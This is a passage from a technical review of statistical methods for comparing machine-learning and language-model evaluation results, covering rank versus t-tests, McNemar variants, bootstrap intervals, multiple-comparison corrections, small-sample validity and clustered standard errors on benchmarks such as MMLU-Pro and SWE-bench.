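The choice therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. Demšar (2006), whose *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* did the most to spread rank tests in machine learning, writes that it should depend partly on "what we intend to measure". Two of Demšar's three objections to the t-test concern the meaning of an average. Error rates from different domains may not be comparable, in which case their average is meaningless. Averages are also sensitive to outliers, so excellent performance on one data set can make up for poor performance on the rest, while most users would prefer a classifier that does well on as many problems as possible. The third objection, about normality in small samples, belongs with the 30-item rule.

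These objections are sound for Demšar's problem, in which each observation is a whole data set. A sample typically contains far fewer than 30 data sets, from fields as different as medicine and voting records. In one of Demšar's examples, tuning a setting of the decision-tree learner C4.5 changes its score on 14 data sets by between −0.008 and +0.063. The Wilcoxon rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is no more than 21. A paired t-test on the same numbers leads to the same conclusion, with t = 2.85 and p = 0.014. The tests often agree because a method that wins on more data sets usually has the higher average as well.

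The objections also apply to a leaderboard that averages a model's results on several benchmarks. Five points on a benchmark where every model scores above 90% may be worth much more than five points where scores are near 40%. The objections are much weaker within one benchmark of right-or-wrong questions. Two models' scores on a question differ by at most 1, so no single question can dominate the average. Anyone who reports accuracy has already judged that weighting every question equally suits the benchmark's purpose.

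Optimization researchers face the opposite situation and have better reasons for using ranks. Birattari and colleagues tuned an algorithm that looks for short round trips through 300 to 500 cities. A trip through 500 cities is normally longer than one through 300, so the same saving in distance is proportionally smaller. Ranking candidates within each instance removes that difference in scale. Their stated goal was still the lowest expected trip length, which is an average. They defended ranks mainly because they wanted to drop candidates after very few instances, when the usual justification for a t-test on non-normal data does not yet apply.

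Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, make a more principled case. If one optimizer reaches a value of 47.3 on a problem and another reaches 52.1, the first did better, but whether 4.8 is a large gap depends on how hard such an improvement is. Rescaling each problem's results from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. It requires a best and a worst value for every problem. If those come from the observed runs, adding a third algorithm can move them and change how the first two compare. Rescaling also treats equal differences as equal improvements, although going from 0.2 to 0.1 may be much harder than going from 0.9 to 0.8.

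They propose comparing algorithms by win probability, which is the chance that one beats the other on a randomly drawn problem, counting a tie as half a win. In the graded example, A's win probability is 0.70 even though its average is lower. For right-or-wrong scores, the win probability is 1/2 + δ/2, where δ is the mean paired difference, so it is 0.53 for the 300-item comparison. A developer who ranks right-or-wrong answers is therefore still estimating the difference in accuracy, but on a different scale.

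Using ranks also has drawbacks. Wurth and colleagues acknowledge that when scores are on a meaningful scale that is comparable across problems, an analysis that uses the sizes of the differences needs fewer problems to reach the same conclusion. A rank test also gives a rare disaster no more weight than a narrow loss, which is wrong for a coding agent that occasionally deletes a user's files, for example.

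Another problem arises only with three or more models. A model's average rank depends on which other models are included, and adding one can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on 120 of 200 graded items and loses on 80. Comparing only these two models favours A, with a Friedman statistic of 8.0 and p = 0.005. Now add a model C that comes last on the 120 items and between B and A on the 80. A's average rank becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and B's becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The pairwise comparison used in F-Race now favours B, with p = 0.02, although no score of A or B has changed. Tests based on average ranks are nevertheless standard, and Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) observe that most books on nonparametric statistics recommend one for comparing pairs after a Friedman test. The reversal cannot happen with right-or-wrong scores, because their rank sums always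 order models by accuracy, or when each pair is ranked separately.

### Does the premise hold for CAPO?

Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) relay the advice that Zehle and colleagues cite in *Hyperparameter Optimization*: the t-test is preferable when scores on different instances are commensurable and the goal is the best average. The irace user guide similarly recommends the t-test when the winner should have the best average, and the Friedman test, the default in most settings, when the winner should be among the best on as many instances as possible. The CAPO paper mentions only commensurability, but its stated objective is the expected score, so it meets both conditions.

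On plain right-or-wrong scores this would hardly matter, because the t-test and the rank tests reach nearly the same result for every pair. But CAPO subtracts a penalty for prompt length, which lowers all of a prompt's item scores by the same small amount and so breaks every tie.

Suppose that A and B are two prompts with the results in the 300-item table, and that A's score on each item is reduced by 0.001 relative to B's because A is slightly longer. The mean paired difference falls from 0.060 to 0.059, and t from 2.47 to 2.43. If the Friedman test ranked the penalized scores, B would win all 246 items on which the prompts had tied, as well as the 18 it had already won. B would then lead 264 to 36, with a Friedman statistic of 173, even though A is six percentage points more accurate and the penalty is only a tenth of a point.

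A t-test avoids this because it weighs the penalty against accuracy in the same unit, and A would keep the higher average until its extra penalty reached 0.06. The premise is therefore correct for CAPO, and it matters mainly because of the length penalty, although Zehle and colleagues do not give this reason.

### Comparing more than two models

With three or more models, the F-test and the Friedman test can each serve as an omnibus test, a single test of whether any of the models differ, which a single t-test cannot do. The habit of running an omnibus test first and comparing pairs only if it is significant owes much to Demšar, who surveyed the papers at a leading machine-learning conference from 1999 to 2003. Between a quarter and a half of the relevant papers used some statistical procedure to compare methods overall, and only a few each year corrected for multiple tests. Demšar complained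 that many authors drew conclusions from a matrix of McNemar tests instead of using analysis of variance or the Friedman test.

The second stage needs a correction for the number of pairs. Holm's method and Tukey's test are common alternatives to Bonferroni's correction. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with alpha/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with alpha/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. Tukey's test uses the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest of K averages when all the models are equal, so it accounts for the pairs sharing models.

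The table gives the gap, in standard errors, that one pair needs for significance at 5% on a large set of items.

| Models | Pairs | Tukey | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.10 | 3.20 |

The gap between A and B is 2.47 standard errors (p = 0.014), which would still be significant if one more model were added to the comparison, but not if two were. Holm's method could still find it significant among four models if three of the other five pairs had smaller p-values and passed, because the threshold for A and B would then be 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Tukey's test is slightly more powerful than Bonferroni's, but Mandujano Reyes cautions that it is exact only when every model has answered every item and the errors are independent with equal variance. Bonferroni and Holm don't require these conditions,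 as long as the individual p-values are valid.

Mandujano Reyes simulated comparisons of four equally good models. The repeated-measures F-test gave a false positive in 5.2% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Bonferroni-corrected pairwise tests and 19.2% for uncorrected ones. The uncorrected rate is below the 26.5% expected from six independent tests because the six comparisons reuse the same four models, so their errors tend to occur together.

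The 5.2% applies only when all the models are equal. With five equally good models and one very weak one, the omnibus test will be significant almost every time. Uncorrected comparisons among the five good models would then produce at least one false positive about 29% of the time. A significant omnibus test therefore does not justify uncorrected pairwise tests, although Birattari and colleagues use it that way in F-Race.

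An omnibus test can also miss a real difference. Suppose the best and worst of six models are 3 standard errors apart, and the other four are exactly in the middle. The p-value for the extreme pair is 0.0027, and multiplying by 15 for Bonferroni gives 0.04, which is significant. But F is only 1.8, with a p-value of 0.11, because the four middle models lower the average variation between models. A developer who followed the two-stage rule would never test the pair.

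Another drawback of the F-test is that its pooled residual assumes sphericity, meaning that the paired differences vary by the same amount for every pair of models. In Kotawala's figures for the top of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, one pair of neighbouring models had a correlation of 0.93 and another had 0.45, which suggests that this assumption can be far from true. A pooled standard error is then too large for similar models and too small for dissimilar ones. Separate paired tests avoid this by estimating a standard error for each pair.

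Paired tests with Holm's correction are enough for most leaderboards. They limit the chance of making any false claim, even without an omnibus test, and they identify which models differ. An omnibus test is useful when the question is whether there is any difference at all, for example whether wording matters across twenty paraphrases of a prompt.

Testing fewer pairs also helps. Demšar argued that most studies aim to show that a new method beats the existing ones. With six models, that takes 5 comparisons instead of 15, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.0033. The analyst must choose these comparisons before seeing the scores, because picking the top model afterwards and comparing it with the rest implicitly uses all 15 pairs. For studies where all pairs matter, Demšar described the Nemenyi test, a rank-based counterpart of Tukey's test. García and Herrera studied more powerful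 procedures in their 2008 follow-up, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models on real data shows how much each of these choices matters. The models have 6 to 7 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Mandujano Reyes picked them because their scores are close, from 23.8% to 29.1%.

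The omnibus F is 4.45 (p = 0.00048) after removing the variation between questions, compared with 2.90 (p = 0.013) in an analysis of variance that ignores which question each answer belongs to. The ratio of the two F values implies an average correlation of about 0.35 between the models' scores. That is lower than the 0.60 between A and B, so pairing helps less, cutting the standard error of a typical gap between models by about a fifth.

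Without correction, five pairs of models differ significantly whether or not the tests are paired. Correcting the paired tests leaves three, so Mandujano Reyes concludes that the correction matters for these models and pairing barely does. The conclusion about pairing depends partly on the significance threshold. Without correction, pairing lowers the gap needed for significance from about 3.2 points to 2.5, and none of the 15 gaps lies between those values. With Bonferroni's correction, pairing lowers the required gap from about 4.7 points to 3.8. This raises the number of significant pairs from one to three, since only the 5.3-point gap between the best and worst models is large enough for the unpaired tests.

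One of those three is barely significant. Mistral-7B-v0.1 leads Yi-6B by 3.8 points, and in a paired test the p-value is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates a single standard error for all pairs and allows for differences between subjects. The standard error rose from 1.28 to 1.30 points, and the p-value became 0.0034, just above the threshold. Both analyses are defensible, and a careful report would call this pair borderline whichever one its author had planned.

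## How many questions a t-test needs

CAPO's third premise is that 30 observations are enough for a paired t-test on non-normal data. Over the full 300 items, A and B disagree on 54, and all the common tests lead to the same conclusion. In a batch of 30, they would disagree on only five or six items, and the result can depend on which test is used.

### What has to be normal

The t distribution is exact only if the paired differences are normal. For other data, the test relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal for almost any distribution of single draws. The mean difference must therefore be close to normal over repeated draws of items, but the scores don't have to be. *Statistical validity conditions*, a section of an online textbook, states the condition this way. It gives a rough figure of 25 differences and notes that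 some books give 30. Runestone Academy's *summary paired differences* requires more than 30.

Runestone's summary adds that differences can be closer to normal than the skewed scores they come from. This helps when comparing models because, if A and B are equally good, a discordant item is as likely to give a difference of +1 as −1. The differences are therefore symmetric around zero even if both models get 95% of items right.

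A normally distributed mean does not guarantee that the t-test is accurate, because t divides the mean by a standard error estimated from the same items. Hesterberg (2014) warns in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that for skewed data t is twice as skewed as the mean, in the opposite direction. Right-or-wrong items cause a different problem in small batches, where the estimated standard error depends heavily on how many discordant items happen to turn up.

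### Where the number 30 comes from

Zehle and colleagues take the rule from an encyclopedia entry on paired tests by Hsu and Lachenbruch (2014), but it is common throughout statistics. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, lists it beside other recommendations that range from 10 observations to 114,000. The lowest comes from a different Miller, writing in 1986, who thought 10 might do if mild skewness in the mean is acceptable. The highest comes from applying a formula by Boos and Hughes-Oliver to very skewed data from online commerce:

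n ≥ (5.66γ)²

Here γ is the skewness of the data, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. The formula is meant to ensure that 95% intervals contain the true mean at least 94% of the time.

For exponential data it gives 129 observations. Hesterberg gets 4,815 for the same data by requiring the error on each side of the interval to be within 0.25 percentage points of 2.5%. Whether a sample is large enough depends on how much error is acceptable, and Owen adds that no sharp line separates a sufficient n from n − 1.

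None of these rules was designed for differences that are mostly zero. The paired differences between A and B have a skewness of 0.38, for which the formula requires only five items. Five items would contain one discordant item on average, which is too few to compare two models.

### A batch of 30 right-or-wrong items

Suppose A and B disagree on k items in a batch of 30 and A wins all of them. McNemar's Q is then k, and t² = 29k/(30 − k). The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2/2^k, the probability that k fair coin tosses all land the same way.

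| Discordant items, all won by A | t | t-test p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| **2** | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 1.80 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| **4** | 2.11 | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| **5** | 2.41 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| **6** | 2.69 | 0.012 | 0.031 |

At CAPO's alpha of 0.2, two discordant items are enough for a significant t-test result if both favor the same model, which would happen half the time by chance. At an alpha of 0.05, the t-test needs four discordant items that all favor the same model, and the exact test needs six.

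These p-values don't yet give the t-test's real false-positive rate, because many batches contain too few discordant items to reach significance. For two equally good models that disagree on 10% of items, we can find that rate by adding up the chance of a false positive over every possible number of discordant items. Exactly two turn up in 23% of batches, and one model wins both in half of those, which adds 11 percentage points at alpha 0.2. Three turn up in 24% of batches and all go the same way a quarter of the time, which adds 6 points. Four add 2 points, and five add 4 because a four-to-one split is also significant. Six or more add about 1.5 points. The total is 25%, compared with the stated 20%.

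The same calculation at alpha 0.05 gives 3%, so on the same batches the test has too few false positives at 0.05 and too many at the other alpha. The next table adds models that disagree on 18% of items, as A and B do, and two versions of McNemar's test. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes it less conservative than the exact version.

| Real false-positive rate, 30 items | 10% discordant, alpha 0.05 | 10% discordant, alpha 0.20 | 18% discordant, alpha 0.05 | 18% discordant, alpha 0.20 |
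|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paired t-test** | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.24 |
| **Mid-p McNemar** | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| **Exact McNemar** | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.07 |

The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeds the stated alpha, but when models disagree on 10% of items, it is only about a sixth of the requested 0.2. That would defeat the purpose of CAPO's high alpha. The t-test's rate is much closer to 0.2, but the t-test is also conservative when models disagree on only 3% of items, with a rate of about 0.10.

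For CAPO, the premise is inaccurate, but the resulting error at the first batch is modest. The published pseudocode compares a signed statistic with a critical value, so the test may be one-sided. If it is, a single discordant item would be enough to reject the null hypothesis, since t = 1 has a one-sided p-value of 0.16. The actual false-positive rate at 10% disagreement would then be about 0.24, nearly the same as before.

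The length penalty causes a worse problem. Suppose two prompts give equally correct answers on all 30 items, but one is slightly longer, which lowers its score on every item by 0.001. All 30 paired differences are then identical, so their standard deviation is zero, t is infinite, and the p-value is zero in favor of the shorter prompt, although the batch contains no information about which prompt is more accurate. If the longer prompt is right on an extra 3% of items and never loses one, 40% of batches will contain no item on which only the longer prompt is right, and each of those batches will give a p-value of zero against the better prompt. CAPO does not eliminate a prompt on one such result alone, but the p-value is still wrong.

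*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) uses a simple bound for samples with no discordant items. If none of n independent items is discordant, one can be 95% confident that the true share of discordant items is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 items the bound is 9.5%, so 30 ties are compatible with an accuracy gap of several percentage points.

### Graded scores with rare large losses

Skewness can make a t-test far less reliable with graded scores than with right-or-wrong ones. Suppose coding agent A scores 0.02 higher than agent B on 98% of tasks and 0.98 lower on the other 2%, where it breaks something. Their average scores are equal. A sample of 30 tasks has a 55% chance of containing none of A's failures, and A then leads by 0.02 on every task. The difference is statistically significant in all of those samples, so the t-test's false-positive rate is about 55% at any conventional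 alpha.

At 300 tasks the error rate falls to about 7% at alpha 0.05. Most of these errors still favour the unreliable agent, which is wrongly found to be better 6% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The Boos and Hughes-Oliver formula, which is meant for this kind of problem, gives a required sample of about 1,500 tasks.

Hesterberg found a similar imbalance in 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon. A 95% t interval fell too low 3.5% of the time instead of the expected 2.5%. Cutting that excess to a quarter would take about 16 times as many observations, because errors caused by skewness shrink only with the square root of n.

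### Other tests and what they assume

The exact, mid-p and ordinary McNemar tests all test the null hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate. A continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the gap between wins and losses before squaring it, which brings its p-value close to the exact one.

The sign-flip permutation test works on any kind of score. It keeps the size of each paired difference, flips the signs at random many times, and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are exchangeable on every item, meaning that swapping their scores would not change the probabilities. Chandrahas's software package evalci tries all 2^n sign patterns for up to 12 items and samples them at random for more. With right-or-wrong scores, flipping a zero changes nothing, so only the discordant items matter and the test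 gives the same result as the exact McNemar test.

Hesterberg recalls that Ronald Fisher defended t-tests as a practical approximation to permutation tests, which the computers of the time could not carry out. When the two tests disagree on right-or-wrong scores, the permutation test is the safer choice. It does not help with the two coding agents, which have equal averages but are not exchangeable. In a sample without failures, all 30 signs favour A, so the permutation p-value is about two in a billion. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the agents are exchangeable, but the developer wanted to test whether their averages are equal.

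The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is also limited, because its null hypothesis assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero. It suits small sets of graded scores whose differences are roughly symmetric. With right-or-wrong scores, it reduces to the sign test, which is the same as the exact McNemar test. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses Wilcoxon for the graded scores of 53 linguistics puzzles and McNemar for the right-or-wrong questions inside them. The McNemar analysis has many more observations, but questions from the same puzzle are not independent.

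The paired bootstrap is the main alternative that targets the mean difference. The analyst resamples whole questions, keeping each pair of scores together, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting mean differences as a percentile interval. The analyst can also subtract the observed mean difference from every difference before resampling, so that the data satisfy the null hypothesis, and count how often the resampled mean difference is as large as the observed one. Chandrahas's package includes this version.

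The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it can only resample the values already in the sample. Hesterberg shows that percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. With 30 items, his formula for symmetric data makes them about 6% narrower than t intervals. If a batch has no discordant items, the bootstrap interval is a single point at zero.

A more refined version, the bootstrap t, divides each redrawn mean by its own standard error. It performs much better on skewed continuous data but can fail on discrete data. Owen found intervals of infinite length for samples of 19 counts, because too many redrawn samples had no variation. The same happens when A wins three of 30 items and B wins none, since 4% of the redrawn samples contain no discordant item. Owen fixes this by giving every observation a random positive weight instead of leaving some out.

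The next table shows the results of these methods for the full comparison of A and B and for a batch of 30 items in which A wins all four discordant items.

| Method | 300 items, 36 wins to 18 | 30 items, 4 wins to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired t-test** | p = 0.014 | p = 0.043 |
| **McNemar, chi-squared** | p = 0.014 | p = 0.046 |
| **McNemar, continuity-corrected** | p = 0.021 | p = 0.13 |
| **Exact McNemar or sign-flip** | p = 0.020 | p = 0.125 |
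| **Mid-p McNemar** | p = 0.014 | p = 0.063 |
| **Percentile bootstrap, 95% interval** | 1.3 to 10.7 points | 3.3 to 26.7 points |

With 54 discordant items, every method finds a significant difference at the 0.05 level. With four discordant items, only the t-test, the chi-squared test and the bootstrap do.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior. They give a probability that A is better instead of testing a null hypothesis. For right-or-wrong items, the simplest prior treats every value of A's share of discordant wins as equally plausible. The posterior probability that B is better is then exactly half the two-sided mid-p-value. It is 0.7% for the 300 items, and 3% for the batch of four wins to none. Readers can therefore interpret the result as either a Bayesian analysis or a mid-p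 test, depending on whether they trust priors.

### Two simulation studies that seem to disagree

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that methods based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are unreliable for small benchmarks, which they say are becoming more common because expert-written questions are expensive. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

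For a single model and 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals were also too short. A major cause is that the standard interval fails when accuracy is close to 0 or 1. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 100 questions right 13% of the time, and the standard interval then shrinks to the single value 100%. The Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, avoids this problem and performed well in the simulations. The choice of interval hardly matters with 300 questions and an accuracy nearer the middle. For example, A's Wilson interval is 64.6% to 74.9%, and its standard interval is 64.8% to 75.2%.

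Bowyer and colleagues also simulated pairs of models answering the same questions. They gave each model an independent accuracy, correlated the models' answers, usually positively, and compared intervals for the accuracy gap. With few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals fell far short of their stated coverage. A Bayesian method that models the pairing came closest, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it. It draws 10,000 combinations of accuracies and correlation from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data.

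That comparison favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated accuracies and correlations came from the prior it assumed, which guarantees its intervals the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with other distributions of accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the CLT ones. Drawing the two accuracies independently also makes the average gap between models 33 points. Coverage over such pairs is weak evidence of the false-positive rate for two nearly equal models, which is what usually matters on a leaderboard or in a prompt search.

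Kotawala measured the false-positive rate in simulations where two equally good models answered 500 items. The models' accuracy was 50%, 70% or 90%, and the correlation between their results varied. All five tests (chi-squared, exact, mid-p and continuity-corrected McNemar, and the paired bootstrap) had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. Chance could account for most of that deviation, since each setting had 1,500 simulated comparisons.

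The tests differed more in power. When the chi-squared formula predicted 80% power, the chi-squared, mid-p and bootstrap tests had a median power of 79%, and the exact and continuity-corrected tests had 76%. In the worst setting, the exact test was about 10 points below the target. It loses power because it is conservative, which is a reason to prefer mid-p when a strict guarantee isn't necessary.

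The two studies are compatible. 500 items contain at least 40 discordant items on average anywhere in Kotawala's range of settings, whereas a batch of 30 may contain three. Kotawala tested only an alpha of 0.05, so the results don't cover CAPO's 0.2. Bowyer and colleagues declined to name a number of questions above which the CLT becomes safe, because it would depend too much on context. Their full title offers only a rough guide, warning against using the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints".

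The approximate and exact tests can disagree near the significance threshold even when there are many discordant items. The gap in Kotawala's HellaSwag pair is significant in the approximate test but not in the exact one, although the two models differ on about 550 items, judging from the gap and the approximate p-value. For the six other pairs within two points of each other, the gap was not significant in any of four tests.

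### When no result could be significant

A comparison can have too few possible discordant items to reach significance, as in Sethi's study of methods that check a language model's answer and replace it if it seems unreliable. One experiment used 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. At alpha 0.05, the exact test needs six changes in the same direction, or 10% of the problems. The original model made only four mistakes, so even a method that corrected all four and introduced no new ones would have had a p-value of 0.125.

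Sethi calls the number of initial mistakes the error budget and recommends counting them before the comparison. The same limit applies to any benchmark that models have nearly solved. If the current best model gets 196 of 200 questions right, an improved version can get at most four more right, and no exact test can confirm the improvement at the 0.05 level.

Even with an ample error budget, 60 tasks can reliably detect only very large improvements. Sethi calculates a power of 8% for a true gain of 5 points, 56% for 10 points and 90% for 15 points. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power would take 157 tasks. Sethi assumes that the new method never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so in practice more tasks are usually needed.

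Four corrections on the 60 problems would have been significant in a t-test, with a p-value of about 0.045. A similar disagreement occurred in another of Sethi's experiments, with 60 tasks in a simulated house, where one method gained four tasks and lost none. The bootstrap interval for the gain, 1.7 to 13.3 points, excluded zero, but the exact p-value is 0.125. Sethi treats that gain as a hypothesis for a larger study, partly because each task ran only once.

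### Counting discordant items instead of questions

For right-or-wrong scores, a minimum number of discordant items is more useful than a minimum number of questions. Chandrahas's package uses the exact McNemar test below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test at 25 or more. The cut-off of 25 is a convention. Reaching it takes about 140 items for models that disagree as often as A and B, 250 at 10% disagreement, and 1,000 at the 2.5% seen between some versions of the long-video method. If 300 items contain 30 discordant ones, the t-test has an actual false-positive rate of 4.3% at alpha 0.05 and 20% at alpha 0.2.

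No such count guarantees a reliable t-test on graded scores, because one rare failure can outweigh dozens of small gains. A histogram of the paired differences will usually show skewness in the sample, but not failures that haven't occurred yet, so a developer who expects rare failures needs enough questions to observe several.

The t-test also needs more questions when alpha is stricter, because the normal approximation is worst in the far tails. For comparisons between all pairs of six models, Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0033. If A wins all eight discordant items in a batch of 30, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.003, which is below that threshold, but the exact test gives 0.008. Anyone correcting for many comparisons on a small benchmark should therefore use the exact test, even if the t-test would be adequate for a single comparison at 0.05.

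## What counts as one independent observation

If someone duplicated each of the 300 items that A and B answered, the benchmark would have 600 items and the gap would still be 6 points. The paired t-test would give t = 3.50 and p = 0.0005 instead of 2.47 and 0.014, although the duplicates add no information about the models. This happens because the standard error shrinks with √n, and the formula treats every row of data as an independent observation. Exact duplicates are rare, but many evaluations contain related observations, such as several questions about one passage, ten answers to one question, or scores from classifiers trained on mostly the same data.

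### Questions that share a source

A cluster is a group of items with a common source, such as a reading passage or a code repository. The intra-cluster correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two items from the same cluster. Suppose a cluster has m items, each with a paired difference of variance σ². Their sum then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ICC]

If the items were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies that variance. It is 1 if the ICC is zero, and m if the items in a cluster are copies of each other.

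Suppose the 300 items come from 60 passages with five questions each, and the paired differences have an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 300 items give about as much information as 167 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.3 points and t falls to 1.84. The p-value becomes 0.07, so A's lead is no longer significant.

The analyst can also skip the ICC and compute a clustered standard error directly from the differences:

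SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c T_c²)

Here T_c is the sum of D_i − D̄ over the items in cluster c. When items in a cluster deviate in the same direction, T_c is large in absolute value and the standard error grows. With one item per cluster, the formula gives almost exactly the ordinary standard error. If every item is duplicated within its cluster, T_c and n both double, so the standard error does not change. The clusters are now the observations, so the degrees of freedom for the t distribution are commonly set to the number of clusters minus one.

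Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics problem in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Worth in independent questions |
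|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DROP** | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| **MGSM** | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| **RACE-H** | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These ratios apply to one model's score. They can be much too large for the gap between two models, because pairing removes the difficulty a passage poses for both. The paired differences remain correlated within a passage only if some passages favour A and others favour B. Miller therefore gives a separate clustered formula for paired differences, shown above.

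The mixed-effects model that Mandujano Reyes recommends for clustered benchmarks does not capture this kind of correlation. It gives each cluster and each question a single difficulty that all models share, and both difficulties cancel when we subtract one model's score from another's. It would need another term for each combination of model and subject to allow for subjects that favour one model.

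Kotawala measured the ICC of paired differences on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. The median ICC over the nine pairs of neighbouring models was only 0.001, but with clusters this large, that still gives a design effect of 1.88. Accounting for this raised the number of pairs that fell short of the 80% power standard from four to six. The effect was much larger for the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, which are 6.6 points apart. Their gap comes mostly from particular subjects, so the ICC is 0.036 and the design effect is 31.5. This raises the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, but MMLU-Pro has only 12,032.

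That number assumes that new questions come in new subjects of the same size, so it means 16 subjects instead of 14. With only the existing 14, differences between subjects would keep power below 80%, however many questions each subject had. The gap is still about 2.6 clustered standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02, so clustering weakens the evidence here but doesn't remove it.

Fourteen is also a small number of clusters for estimating an ICC. Kotawala redrew the subjects at random 1,000 times and found five or six pairs below the standard in all but one of the draws. The choice of clusters affected the count more. Splitting each subject in half put five pairs below the standard, and grouping questions into four levels of difficulty put all nine below it. The difficulty levels are questionable clusters, since Kotawala derived them from the answers of the same ten models.

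Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the claim being made. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of all the subjects that MMLU-Pro might have covered, which suits a claim about academic knowledge in general. If the claim concerns only these 14 subjects in these proportions, a new draw of questions would contain the same subjects. Differences between subjects would then add no uncertainty, and the original 432 would be the better figure.

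### How many sources to use

A developer limited to 100 questions also has to decide how many sources to take them from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied this choice on GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate many variants of school mathematics problems. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems 1,000 times from different numbers of templates and scored a small open model on them. The last two columns show how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems.

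| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 × 1** | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| **50 × 2** | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| **20 × 5** | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| **10 × 10** | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for which template each question came from. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.74, so ten variants of each of ten templates have a design effect of 7.7 and give about as much information as 13 independent problems. Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

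The design effect predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √7.7 = 2.8 between the first row and the last, but on held-out templates it grew by a factor of 3.5. The growth was larger because the score of the comparison sample varies less than it would with an unlimited supply of templates. That sample's 100 templates use up much of a limited pool, including 30 of the 40 available at one difficulty level. A formula that accounts for the size of the pool predicted a factor of 3.49, against a measured 3.52. Qiu still recommends the factor of 2.8 for widening an ordinary interval, because that interval also assumes an unlimited supply.

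Clustering by repository is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 repositories. The ICC for a typical system is below 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raises the standard deviation by a quarter, so those 40 tasks give about as much precision as 26 random ones.

With so few sources, resampling them does not give a valid interval. Bootstrapping over repositories produced intervals that covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since one repository contains no information about differences between repositories. Qiu instead estimates the ICC from earlier results. On SWE-bench, the results of three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within about 1%. Widening the ordinary interval accordingly brought its coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated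 samples from both benchmarks. The method failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%.

Qiu warns that differences of 10 points or more between candidates can be noise on a subset with ten templates. But the experiments measured single scores, and pairing removes part of this noise when both candidates answer the same subset. It is not known how much remains, but a developer can avoid most of the problem by spreading the subset over as many sources as possible.

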